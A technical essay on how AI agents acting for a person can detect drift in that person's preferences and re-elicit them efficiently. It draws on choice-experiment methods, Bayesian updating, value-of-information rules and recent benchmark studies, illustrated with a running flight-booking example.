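# Efficient preference re-elicitation for AI agents, using choice-experiment methods

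## Preferences, choice models and drift: what the agent is trying to learn

Preference re-elicitation means questioning someone again to correct an existing model of their preferences. It matters for AI agents that act for a person, called the principal. An agent that books flights or orders groceries relies on an estimate of what its principal wants, and the principal's preferences change. Preference drift is a growing gap between what the principal wants now and the preferences the agent acts on.

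Suppose an agent has booked a principal's flights for a year. From a few early questions and the bookings the principal accepted, it has worked out how much extra the principal will pay to arrive sooner. Then the agent books a cheap flight with a long layover, and the principal swaps it for a direct one. Two weeks later the same thing happens. The agent could ask what has changed, but a busy person will put up with only a few questions, so it needs to ask the most informative ones.

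Market researchers and economists have worked on this kind of question for decades. Conjoint analysis grew out of mathematical psychology and spread through marketing, and its most common form today is the discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between systematically varied options (Brauner, 2026, *From Prompts to Preferences*). Economists came to the subject through transport. In Access Magazine, Daniel McFadden recalls forecasting that San Francisco's new BART railway would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15% and the actual share was 6.2%, though McFadden adds that his forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons. Tests of these methods with AI agents date mainly from 2025 and 2026, so much of the advice for agents still rests on surveys of people.

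### Partworths and the logit model

A choice question asks the principal which of two or more options they would take. The options differ on attributes, such as price or travel time, and each attribute takes levels, such as $300 or five hours. A partworth is the weight of one attribute or level. An option's utility is the sum of its partworths, a single number for how much the principal likes it.

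*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests a small version of the travel problem. A language model acted as booking assistant to a simulated user for five rounds. In each round it saw three flights with different departure times, durations, numbers of stops and costs, recommended one, and then learned which one the user chose. Most of the models stopped improving after one round, while a program that updated its estimates by Bayes' rule kept improving and reached 81% accuracy. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that without special training, the language models often assumed that everyone wants the cheapest option. Those models, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, are now several generations old. Fine-tuning smaller models on the Bayesian program's recommendations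 closed much of the gap.

The simulated users were easier to learn from than people are, though. Their preferences stayed fixed, and they always took the flight with the highest utility. Real people waver, especially when two options are close, and random utility theory makes room for that. Train (2003), in *Logit*, splits utility into a part that the researcher can describe with a formula and a part that the researcher treats as random. If the random part follows a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, the result is the logit model. It gives the probability that the principal takes option A:

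P(A) = exp(s × V(A)) / [exp(s × V(A)) + exp(s × V(B)) + …]

Here V is the describable part of an option's utility, the sum in the denominator runs over every option on offer, and s is the scale, which we set to 1 for now and explain in the next few paragraphs.

Suppose the principal's utility falls by 1.0 for every $100 of price and by 0.6 for every hour of travel. An hour is then worth $60, because paying $60 more lowers utility as much as another hour of travel. If one flight costs $100 more than another but saves two hours, it loses 1.0 on price and gains 1.2 on time, so its utility is 0.2 higher. With two options, the formula gives the probability of choosing the faster flight as 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 0.55. The principal slightly prefers the faster flight but will take the cheaper one 45% of the time.

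### Scale

Scale measures how consistently choices follow utility. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture notes, *Multinomial logit*, show that as the scale approaches zero, all options become equally likely regardless of utility, and that as it grows without limit, the person always chooses the option with the highest utility.

An analyst cannot estimate the scale separately from the partworths, however, because the formula contains only their product, as Hess and Rose explain in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* Someone with strong tastes who chooses carelessly can make the same choices as someone with mild tastes who chooses carefully. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* applies this to market research. Two groups whose estimates differ may have the same average preferences and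 differ only in how decisively they choose. The same is true of one principal at two dates. If every partworth the agent estimates this autumn is half of last spring's, the principal may have the same preferences and just be answering in more of a hurry.

Ratios avoid this problem because the scale multiplies both partworths and cancels when one is divided by the other. The dollar value of an hour is therefore better to track than the time partworth, and also better to ask about. To get a language model's guess at a traveler's partworths, *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) asked it how much the traveler would pay to save an hour and converted the answer, since partworths have no natural units to reason in. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) used the same cancellation to compare 28 language models as hotel bookers. Models with large price weights tended to have large quality weights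 too, mostly because they chose more consistently, so only the ratio of the two weights showed which models favored bargains.

In the example, the value of the principal's hour rises to $100 later in the year because the time partworth goes from 0.6 to 1.0 while the weight on price stays the same. The table compares this change with a change in scale alone. In both flight pairs, one flight saves two hours.

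| | Utility lost per $100 | Utility lost per hour | Value of an hour | Chance of taking the faster flight at $100 extra | Chance at $160 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | 1.0 | 0.6 | $60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Same preferences, scale doubled | 2.0 | 1.2 | $60 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| After the change | 1.0 | 1.0 | $100 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Doubling the scale moves each probability further from one half. The real change raises both probabilities, and the second pair's goes from below one half to above it. An agent that saw answers only to the $100 question would have trouble telling the real change from a doubling of the scale.

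The table also shows when a stale model causes mistakes. An agent using the original partworths pays for a faster flight only when each hour saved costs less than $60. If the faster flight costs $100 extra, or $50 per hour saved, the agent books it, which is still right. If it costs $160 extra, or $80 per hour saved, the agent books the slower flight, but the principal now wants the faster one. The agent errs only when an hour costs between $60 and $100, so a principal who rarely faces such flights could go months without correcting it.

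### Four causes of apparent drift

Corrections like the ones above have at least four possible causes, and asking the principal repairs only some of them.

The principal may really have changed, perhaps after a pay rise or the birth of a child. Most tastes are fairly stable (in *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the user kept returning to the same category in 77% of the preference trajectories), but life events do change some of them, so *HorizonBench* (2026) surveyed 160 people before and after such events. The agent can also cause the change. In the benchmark *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), each user's four-month timeline contains five changes of preference, all resulting from the consequences of something the assistant did. The travel agent could cause such a change by booking a tight connection that the principal then misses. Principals announce some changes but not others, and the scripts in *Adaptive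 Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) include both kinds. When the principal announces a change, the agent may only need to ask how large it is. In either case, the agent's partworths are wrong and the principal can supply better ones, so re-elicitation is the right tool.

A change of context can look the same to the agent as a change in preferences. For example, a principal may always have valued an hour at $60 on holiday and $100 on work trips, and has lately been traveling for work. An agent that replaces $60 with $100 will spend too much on the next family holiday. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a user who likes Coke but wants tea when sleepy, and whose taste later shifts to coffee. The agent should remember tea as a preference that applies when the user is sleepy, but replace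 the old preference when the user's taste shifts to coffee. Asking the principal helps distinguish the two cases only if the question mentions the context, such as the type of trip, and the model can store a separate value for each context.

Sometimes the missing context is who is choosing. Blockbuster once tested an in-store system that recommended ten videos based on a customer's past rentals. *Agents to the Rescue?* (West, Ariely and colleagues, 1999) reports that the system did not account for families sharing a card and never recorded whether anyone had enjoyed the films. Customers did not like it, and Blockbuster withdrew it. An agent that books travel for a couple could also treat two people's tastes as one person's, and questioning only one of them would not reveal the other's tastes.

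Choices are also noisy. Under the original preferences, the principal takes the faster flight at $160 extra 40% of the time, even though the slower one has the higher utility. If five such bookings come up and the principal reviews each one afresh, they will make three or more corrections about 32% of the time, even though their preferences haven't changed and the model needs no repair. New answers from re-elicitation can average out the noise, but they are noisy too, and an agent that gives them too much weight will make a good model worse.

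Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, returned to the flight task and replaced some of the user's choices with random ones. One random choice made no significant difference to how often their fine-tuned models agreed with the ideal Bayesian recommendation, but three significantly reduced agreement. The users' preferences stayed constant, so the experiment shows how well a model withstands noise but not whether it could distinguish noise from drift.

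Finally, the agent may have changed while the principal stayed the same. Replacing a booking agent's language model also changes its default tastes, which fill in whatever the user leaves unsaid. On identical hotel tasks, Kireyev found that GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Models in the same family also differed. GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for an extra point of review score, its Mini version $222 and its Nano version $500. An agent that calculates utilities from stored partworths should be less affected by these defaults, but it still has to retrieve the right partworths. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one user's changing food preferences under two memory designs, one that keeps an edited summary and one that searches stored records. The search design earned a reward 0.18 lower over 20 tasks, mainly because it failed to retrieve relevant memories that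 it had stored.

The principal's answers can't fix a fault in the agent. Asking may even make matters worse, because an agent that attributes its own fault to the principal's tastes will distort a correct preference model to compensate. A simple first check is to compare the disputed bookings with the ones that the stored partworths imply. If they differ, the fault is in the agent, and there is no need to question the principal.

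### How re-elicitation differs from a first questionnaire

Most work on preference questions assumes that the questioner starts with little or no information about the person. Arcanjo and colleagues address this "cold start" and found that a language model's guesses about a new user raised the accuracy of early predictions by 5 to 40 percentage points over an uninformed prior. The prior is the agent's probability distribution over the partworths before an answer arrives. An agent that re-elicits has the opposite problem. It has plenty of information, but some of it is out of date, and its prior is narrow. Liang and colleagues call such an agent "confidently wrong". An agent that asks only when it is uncertain will never ask in this state, so something external, usually a correction, has to prompt it.

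Ordinary Bayesian updating makes the confidence worse, because it assumes that the partworths are the same for every choice the principal has made. It therefore gives last year's answers as much weight as this morning's. Suppose the old answers imply that an hour is worth $60, give or take $5, and a few new ones taken alone suggest $100, give or take $20. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives about $62, so the new answers barely change the agent's estimate.

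But the agent can usually guess which preference has changed. If every correction swaps a slow flight for a fast one, the agent should ask about the trade-off between time and money, and probably not about window seats. A first questionnaire has to cover everything, so the usual measure of its quality, D-error, combines the imprecision of all the partworths. The agent's guess can be wrong, though. The hour would also be worth $100 if the time partworth had stayed at 0.6 and the price partworth had dropped to 0.6 per $100. The principal would then be more willing to spend money in general, and the dollar value of every other attribute would have risen too. A perk with a partworth of 0.3, for example, would have gone from $30 to $50. Questions that trade time against price will show that the exchange rate between them has changed, but to learn which partworth changed, the agent also needs a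 question that trades price against a third attribute.

Survey researchers also have much more data than the agent. The Swissmetro survey of Swiss travelers, one of the datasets that Arcanjo and colleagues use, holds nine choices from each of 1,191 people, or more than 10,000 in all, so one person's mistaken answer has little effect on the estimates. The travel agent may get only five answers, all from one person. A population average can help it start, but knowing how much the average traveler values an hour is of limited use when its own principal's preferences have just changed.

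In return, the agent sees a continuing stream of real choices. A researcher seldom sees respondents again after a survey closes, but the agent keeps booking flights, which the principal accepts or swaps. Because real money is at stake, these choices avoid hypothetical bias (the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when it counts). Liang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent needs this feedback. If preferences switch now and then and the agent learns only from questions it asks before acting, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If it updates after the first mistake following each switch, it makes about one mistake per switch. The proof assumes that each correction reveals the right action without error, which isn't true of a principal who picks the less preferred flight 45% of the time. A single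 swapped flight therefore can't establish how much the principal values an hour, but the agent can use the next few bookings, as well as its questions, to check its estimate.

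## Telling a changed preference from noise, and deciding whether to ask

To judge whether a few swapped flights reflect a changed preference, the agent needs to know how often people's preferences change and how often people contradict their earlier choices when nothing has changed. Researchers have measured both, though not in travel and not in the same people.

### How much people change

The human study behind *HorizonBench* surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, people described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six preferences again. The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. For 17.5% of these events, between two and five of the six ratings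 had changed by at least three points.

The 17.5% figure depends heavily on the three-point threshold. With a threshold of one point, 69.6% of events count as changing preferences, and with four points only 6.6% do. Many of the one-point moves are probably noise, since a person can easily mark a 5 one week and a 6 the next without any change in preference. The estimate also doesn't subtract the movement that would have happened without the event. Almost all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. So 17.5% is a rough guide to how often a planned new experience changes preferences within two weeks. We can infer little from it about how preferences change over an uneventful year, or after something as large as the birth of a child.

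The best evidence on noise comes from a very different kind of choice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, response instability averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair. It was higher when the pair involved more trade-offs and when a model of the person's choices gave the two patients similar scores, as the logit model predicts.

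The researchers counted an answer as unstable when it differed from the person's usual answer to that pair. An agent with only one earlier answer to compare against will see more disagreement, because the earlier answer may have been the unusual one. If someone departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, two of their answers to the same pair will differ about 26% of the time.

People also differ widely in how consistently they choose. In *DRACULA* (2026), a study of which steps users want a research agent to take, 18 users returned to four of their own queries and picked the steps again. Agreement with their first picks, where 1 is perfect, was 0.67 overall and ranged from 0.43 to 0.95 across users. Some of the changes had reasons. One user first wanted a report to open with definitions of fall detection because they suited its audience, but later rejected the same step as unnecessary.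 The user had imagined sharing the report the first time and reading it the second, so the change may have come from the context rather than the user's taste. An agent that has worked for one principal for a long time should use that principal's own rate of inconsistency instead of a survey figure.

### Weighing a run of corrections

Given a rate of change and a rate of noise, the agent can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the principal has changed. Suppose the agent knows the principal's usual answers to five choices, and the principal reverses three of them when the choices come up again. Assume that a stable principal reverses an answer 15% of the time and a changed principal does so 50% of the time, which means that a changed principal's old answers no longer predict the new ones.

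If the principal's preference has changed, any particular run of five answers has probability 0.5⁵, or 0.031. If the preference is stable, a particular run with three reversals has probability 0.15³ × 0.85², or 0.0024. Such a run is therefore about 13 times as likely if the preference has changed. If the agent began with a 17.5% probability of change, or odds of 0.21 to 1, multiplying those odds by 13 gives about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%.

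The 17.5% comes from data on everyday tastes, the 15% comes from unrelated decisions about strangers' kidneys, and the 50% is an assumption. The result therefore illustrates the method and isn't an estimate for any real principal. The table shows how much the 73% depends on the noise.

| How often a stable principal reverses an answer | Probability of change after 2 reversals in 5 | After 3 | After 4 |
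|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 69% | 97% | over 99% |
| 15% | 32% | 73% | 94% |
| 20% | 24% | 56% | 84% |
| 40% | 16% | 22% | 30% |

The last row fits the flight example. When the faster flight costs $160 extra, a principal with the original preferences takes it 40% of the time, so even four reversals leave the agent fairly sure that nothing has changed. A reversal is much better evidence when the original preferences more strongly favored the other option. For example, a flight that saves five hours for $400 extra still costs $80 per hour saved, but a principal with the original preferences would take it 27% of the time and one with the changed preferences 73%, compared with 40% and 60% for the $160 flight.

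The starting probability matters too. When an event in the *HorizonBench* study shifted several preferences, it shifted 2.6 of the six on average, so the chance that it shifted any particular one was nearer 8% than 17.5%. If an agent needs to know only the value of travel time and starts from 8%, three reversals in five will raise its estimated probability of a change to about 50%.

A simpler method is to count conflicts and act when there are too many. *Detecting and adapting to change in user preference* (2005) describes such a system for medical decisions. One indicator tracked conflicts between the current model and observed preferences. The other inferred the patient's attitude to risk from questions about gambles, using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its average. When either indicator passed a preset threshold, the system relearned its model,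 which improved its performance on real patients' preferences with simulated changes. A threshold is easy to apply, but someone has to choose it, and the table suggests that the right number of reversals varies a lot between kinds of choice.

An agent that relies on repeated choices can also miss a change altogether. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models across sessions. They then split participants at the median on how much their models differed and on how often they reversed their answers to repeated pairs. Fifty-five people reversed their answers often while their models stayed fairly steady, which looks like noise. Another 49 answered the repeated pairs consistently even though their models shifted, so an agent that checked only those pairs would have missed the shift. The models also differed slightly more when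 the sessions were further apart. Noise alone wouldn't cause that, because a careless answer is as likely after one day as after ten. But this test used 60 answers per session, far more than a travel agent can expect to get.

Finally, the agent has to work out how broadly a change applies. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, separate stable values from preferences that hold in one context and goals that last a single session. A principal who wants the fastest flight to a wedding this weekend has a single-session goal, which the agent should forget on Monday. In tests where simulated users switched context, their system correctly limited a preference to its context 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a memory that replaced whatever the user contradicted.

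### Ruling out a fault in the agent

In the calculations above, a reversal comes from either the principal or chance, but the agent may have changed instead. A replay test can check for this. The agent stores a set of the principal's past choices and records how many it could reproduce when it was working well. After a software update, or when corrections accumulate, it tries to reproduce the same choices again. The test uses only past choices, so it takes none of the principal's time and a new preference can't affect the result. If the agent reproduces fewer choices than before, it needs repair before it asks the principal any questions.

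The baseline is the agent's own earlier score, because no agent will reproduce every choice of someone who wavers. Suppose an agent used to reproduce 36 of 40 stored choices and now reproduces 28. If it still had a 90% chance of getting each choice right, it would score 28 or lower less than once in a thousand replays.

The replay should run through the whole agent, including its memory, and include some difficult cases. One user in *VitaBench 2.0* wanted food only from merchants rated 4.3 or higher and never changed this rule. The memory design that searches stored records failed to retrieve the rule, and the agent ordered from a merchant rated 4.0. Three tasks later it failed to retrieve the rule again but happened to choose a merchant rated 4.7, so the order passed. A replay in which every good option has a high rating would have missed this fault, but a choice between merchants rated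 4.2 and 4.4 would have been more likely to reveal it.

It is hard to say how often such faults develop in practice. *Agent Drift* (2026) simulated 847 workflows in which several language-model agents worked together over many interactions. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions and then sped up. The stability score fell more than twice as fast between interactions 300 and 400 as in the first 100. These results suggest that an agent should run the replay at regular intervals as well as after updates. But they are projections from a simulation, not measurements of deployed agents, so they can't be used to set the interval.

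A successful replay rules out a fault in the agent only for situations like the stored ones. It also can't show whether the stored choices still reflect what the principal wants.

### Changes that nobody announces

So far the agent has had corrections to work with. A small example shows how Liang and colleagues prove that it needs them.

In a hypothetical series of 100 bookings, each with two possible flights, the right choice changes once, at a random point. The agent's model shows no uncertainty, so the agent doesn't ask, and it doesn't learn from corrections. It gets the same requests and flight options no matter when the change happens, so its choices can't depend on the timing. If it keeps making the old choice, it will be wrong about 50 times on average. The best it can do is switch at the halfway point, which still averages 25 mistakes, compared with one for an agent that updates after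 its first correction.

A companion result covers the opposite problem, in which preferences stay fixed but the agent doesn't know some of them. Corrections alone are inefficient here because the agent learns only by making mistakes. Asking questions before acting can prevent them. If each yes-or-no question at least halves the probability of a wrong choice, two questions cut it to a quarter or less. Suppose an agent receives corrections and also asks two questions about each unclear request. Over 100 bookings with two changes of preference and 20 unclear requests, it would make at most seven mistakes on average, two from the changes and five from the unclear requests.

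Besides error-free corrections, the proofs assume that principals answer questions truthfully and without noise. The most important assumption for re-elicitation, though, is that the agent asks only when its own model is uncertain. Questions fail to reveal the change only because the agent never asks them. If it asked a reliable check question every ten bookings, whatever its model implied, it would make at most about ten mistakes per change. The result is therefore a reason not to use the agent's own uncertainty as the only trigger for questions. It does not rule out scheduled checks or questions prompted by news from the principal's life.

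Liang and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated users. The agents learned each user's preferences, took a test without feedback, learned again after the preferences had changed, and took a second test. In household tasks such as fetching a drink, the agent that could only ask questions before acting scored 54% on the first test and 36% on the second, which was worse than the 45% of an agent with no memory. The agent that asked questions had stopped asking because its notes looked certain. The agent that learned only from corrections scored 68% both times, and one with both kinds of feedback scored 71% and then 69%.

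The shopping results were less stark. The agent that could only ask beforehand improved from 34% to 56%, while the agent that only received corrections scored 67% on the second test and the agent that did both scored 70%. The way the researchers changed the preferences may explain part of the difference. They systematically reversed the household users' preferences, which made the old notes bad advice. In shopping they reshuffled the preferences at random, so some of the old notes could still be right.

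### What current models do

*HorizonBench* tests whether language models notice on their own that a preference has gone out of date. Its simulated users have preferences that change after a life event, and they mention the event but not the new preference. The model reads about six months of conversation and picks the best of five replies, one of which suits the old preference.

The researchers tested 25 models: eight from OpenAI (from GPT-4o to GPT-5), nine Gemini models (from 2.0 Flash-Lite to 3.1 Pro) and eight Claude models (from 3.5 Haiku to Opus 4.5). Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% of answers correct. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Every model exceeded 25%, so sticking to old preferences was a consistent weakness. But it accounted for only a small part of the errors,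 since the excess was small and the models did poorly even on preferences that hadn't changed. Those poor results are partly by design, because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models get wrong without seeing the history.

Newer models still have trouble. On a sample of 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra answered 28.5% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively, over the relevant conversations alone. A good question to the principal would produce such a sentence.

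People could often infer the new preference from the event. Given the old preference and the user's messages about the event, a majority of three annotators chose the intended new value for 87% of a sample of 60 questions. Updating on this basis would still be risky for an agent, because the benchmark tests only events that did change a preference. In the human study, only 17.5% of events shifted several preferences by three points or more. If the principal gets a new job, the agent should therefore ask about travel before changing the partworths. The agent should also record the event when the user mentions it, because it may not find it later. A standard keyword search of the history found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking messages at random.

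Models also tend not to ask when they should. For *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, researchers at Meta and the University of Southern California had annotators choose between replies in 500 dialogues. When a preference was well established, 90% of the annotators' choices went to a reply that simply acted on it. When the preference had become doubtful, only 8.5% did. The rest were split mainly between confirming the preference (28%), asking an open question (27%) and hedging by offering options (27%).

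The researchers then tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and four smaller open models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. On average, the models mainly acted on the old preference in 59% of replies when that preference was doubtful, and in 52% after the user had revised it. With doubtful preferences, they picked a suitable reply from a list 82% of the time but wrote one only 37% of the time.

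Prompting with explicit instructions and worked examples didn't fix this. It mostly made the models more cautious everywhere, including where the preference was settled. Training helped more, raising the share of suitable replies in the four open models from 48% to about 66%. When the researchers told the models which strategy to use, the models carried it out on 95% of turns. This may be the most useful finding for someone building an agent, because a separate program could decide whether to ask and leave only the wording to the language model.

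However, the annotators judged single replies and never used an assistant that kept checking with them. Their choices show that people accept questions about doubtful preferences, but not how many questions they would tolerate.

### When a question is worth its cost

The standard rule is to ask when the expected improvement in later decisions outweighs the burden of the interruption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea, the value of information, to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

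The agent in the earlier example is 73% sure that its principal's preference has changed. If it has, an hour saved is worth $100 to the principal; if not, it is worth $60. The agent can book a flight that saves two hours for an extra $160. Those two hours are worth either $200 or $120, so a wrong choice costs the principal $40 in both cases. Without asking, the agent books the faster flight and has a 27% chance of being wrong. If it instead asks a question that the principal answers misleadingly 15% of the time, and follows the answer, its chance of being wrong drops to 15%. Asking therefore lowers the chance of a $40 mistake by 12 percentage points, which is worth $4.80.

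We assume the interruption costs $5 in time and attention, though fatigue from repeated questions would add to this. The table applies the same calculation to other bookings.

| Situation | Cost of a wrong choice | Value of the question | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-refundable ticket | $40 | $4.80 | No, narrowly |
| One ticket that the principal can swap for free, with $2 of effort | $2 | $0.24 | No |
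| Non-refundable tickets for a group of ten with the same preferences | $400 | $48 | Yes |
| Ten similar non-refundable tickets over the coming year | $40 each | Up to $48 | Yes |

As the last row shows, re-elicitation can be worthwhile even when no single booking justifies it, because a corrected partworth improves every later choice that depends on it. The $48 is an upper limit because the agent would also learn from corrections during the year and the gain comes only from flights on which an hour costs between $60 and $100.

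Hossain and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Asking is better than not asking when the cost of the question, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake, plus the error rate of the answer is lower than the error rate without asking. For the single ticket, the question costs $5 and a mistake costs $40, so the sum is 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.275. This is just above the 0.27 error rate without asking, so not asking is slightly better. Their own system used a simpler rule and asked when it was too unsure what to do with a new statement about the user's preferences. It asked on 7.8% of turns in their benchmark. The benchmark's labels called for a question in about 79% of the cases where it asked, and it failed to ask in 30% of the cases where they called for one.

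Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to whether a question is worth asking. An agent may not know whether its principal likes window seats, but if the airline assigns seats at random, the answer won't change anything. The system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) simulates the answers a user might give and works out the best action after each. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is better than that of acting now. In tests where GPT-5.4-mini answered ambiguous questions, methods that ask in order to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as this system but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

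In a test on household cooking, the system satisfied 56–59% of the simulated users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as the system. An agent that always asked did about six points worse than the system. Giving ordinary models more time to reason was no substitute for the system, because above a low level of reasoning effort they asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning to polish their answers.

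*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in four domains, including flight booking. Weighing the expected gain from a question against the user's effort matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds, without any tuning. The advantage was up to 1.36 utility points when questions took a lot of effort to answer.

When an action is reversible, mistakes do less harm, as in the table's second row, and the agent can learn from any correction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore add the expected value of a correction to the value of acting. When simulated users could correct answers afterwards, their system relied on those corrections and asked less, while every other method they compared asked more. But the simulated users checked every answer. A principal who doesn't look closely at a booking won't correct it, and the agent may take the silence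 for approval, so a free swap is worth less when the principal seldom reviews the agent's work.

The system also looks only one question ahead, which can undervalue asking. If the agent is 90% sure of a change, one contrary answer from a source that is wrong 15% of the time lowers its confidence only to 61%. The agent would act the same way whatever the answer, so the rule gives the question no value. Two independent contrary answers would lower its confidence to 22% and reverse the decision. A short series of questions can therefore be worth asking even when a single question is not.

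How much an interruption burdens the principal depends on its timing and on what else needs their attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that need the same person's attention. Searching for the missing information first leaves that person's attention free for other tasks, and an agent that still has to ask can keep working while it waits. A travel agent could check the principal's calendar before asking whether a trip is for work. If it still needs to ask how much an hour is worth to the principal, it can hold the question until they next open the app, unless it has to buy a non-refundable ticket before then.

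## What the agent should carry over from earlier answers

Once the agent has decided to ask, it needs a starting belief for the new answers to update. The old model is the obvious choice, but the agent has to decide how much weight to give it.

In the running example, the old answers put an hour at $60 with a standard deviation of $5. Four new answers together point to $100 with a standard deviation of $10, or about $20 for each answer alone. (These are round numbers. A single choice between two flights would usually reveal less.) If both estimates follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, Bayes' rule weights each by its precision, which is one divided by the variance:

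(60/5² + 100/10²) / (1/5² + 1/10²) = 68

After four answers, the agent estimates that the user values an hour at $68, so it still books the slower flight when saving an hour costs $80. Forty answers of the same quality would raise the estimate to $89, and 400 would raise it to $98, so the starting belief matters most when there are few answers. If the agent widens the standard deviation of its old estimate to $30 before asking, the same four answers raise the estimate to $96.

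Discarding the old model completely would give $100, but it also has drawbacks. If the principal hasn't changed and the four answers happen to point to $70, an agent that kept the old belief moves only to $62, while one that discarded it moves to $70. The second agent has also lost its information about seats, airlines and departure times, and will have to ask more questions to recover it. The starting belief also affects which questions look informative, although some designs still work well when it is wrong.

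### Widening and down-weighting

The simplest remedy keeps the old estimate as the center and adds variance:

new variance = old variance + (typical size of a change)²

If an agent expects the value of an hour to have moved by about $30 in either direction, it adds 30² to the earlier variance of 5², which gives a standard deviation of just over $30. If it expects slow drift instead, it can add a little variance every month.

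Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they combine a new trial with data from earlier ones. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for doing this, including "elastic" ones that increase the variance more when the old and new data disagree more. With only four new answers, though, much of the disagreement could be noise.

The power prior works on the old answers instead of the estimate. It raises their likelihood (the probability of those answers, given the partworths) to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

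new prior ∝ (likelihood of the old answers)^*a* × initial prior

The initial prior is the agent's vague belief before it had any answers. Setting *a* to 1 keeps the old answers at full weight, and setting it to 0 discards them. In between, *N* old answers count as roughly *a* × *N*. For example, 16 old answers with a standard deviation of $20 each give a combined standard deviation of $5. Setting *a* to 0.25 makes them count as four answers, which widens the standard deviation to $10.

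For a single estimate, the power prior is just another way to widen the variance. It becomes more useful when the old answers come from several sources, because each source can have its own weight. An agent might give last month's bookings more weight than a questionnaire from two years ago. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a version that estimates all the weights together.

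Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that best predicts the new answers on average:

*a* = *d* / (2*ND* + *d*)

Here *d* is the number of partworths, and *D* measures how differently a person would answer the same question under the old and new preferences, with zero meaning no difference. For a single bell-shaped estimate, the formula reduces to the widening rule above, with the actual change in place of the typical one. The formula also limits how much the old answers can count, however many there are. If the value of an hour has changed by $10, together they count for at most four new answers, and if it has changed by $40, for at most a quarter of one.

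The agent doesn't know the size of the change, which is what it is trying to learn. But a rough guess is enough, because using twice the best weight reduces accuracy only slightly. Giving full weight to a large set of outdated answers, however, makes predictions worse than ignoring them. For models like the logit, the formula is only a guide, because its derivation assumes many more new answers than an agent is likely to get.

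Reznik also proves that keeping all the old answers at reduced weight works better than keeping a few at full weight, because the larger set is less noisy. This assumes that the old answers all reflect the same earlier preferences. If the principal had a child in March, the agent should give April's answers more weight than January's.

### Keeping open the possibility of no change

Both methods make the agent choose one degree of doubt in advance. A mixture prior lets the new answers help decide:

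new prior = *w* × old belief + (1 − *w*) × wide belief

The weight *w* is the probability that nothing has changed. In the earlier example, three reversals in five choices gave a 73% probability of change, so *w* starts at 0.27. The agent then raises or lowers *w* according to which belief better predicted the new answers. It should count each answer only once, so the reversals that produced the 73% can't also be among the four new answers.

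The table compares the resulting estimates. The wide belief has a standard deviation of $30 around $60.

| Starting belief | New answers point to $70 | $80 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old belief, unchanged | $62 | $64 | $68 |
| Wide belief | $69 | $78 | $96 |
| Mixture of the two | $66 | $75 | $96 |
| No old belief | $70 | $80 | $100 |

When the answers indicate $100, the probability of change rises from 73% to over 99%, and the mixture gives almost the same estimate as the wide belief. When they indicate $70, the probability falls to 58% and the estimate stays closer to $60. The mixture therefore protects the agent somewhat against a false alarm without making it miss a large change.

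### Loosening only the partworths in doubt

An agent with ten partworths rarely has reason to doubt them all. It can widen each one separately:

new variance of partworth *j* = old variance of partworth *j* + *q*ⱼ

The extra variance *q*ⱼ is large for the partworths suspected of having changed and small for the others. Chen and colleagues describe a related method, the commensurate prior, which centers each new coefficient on its old value and estimates how closely to hold it to that value. The "spike-and-slab" form of this prior lets a coefficient stay almost the same or change a lot.

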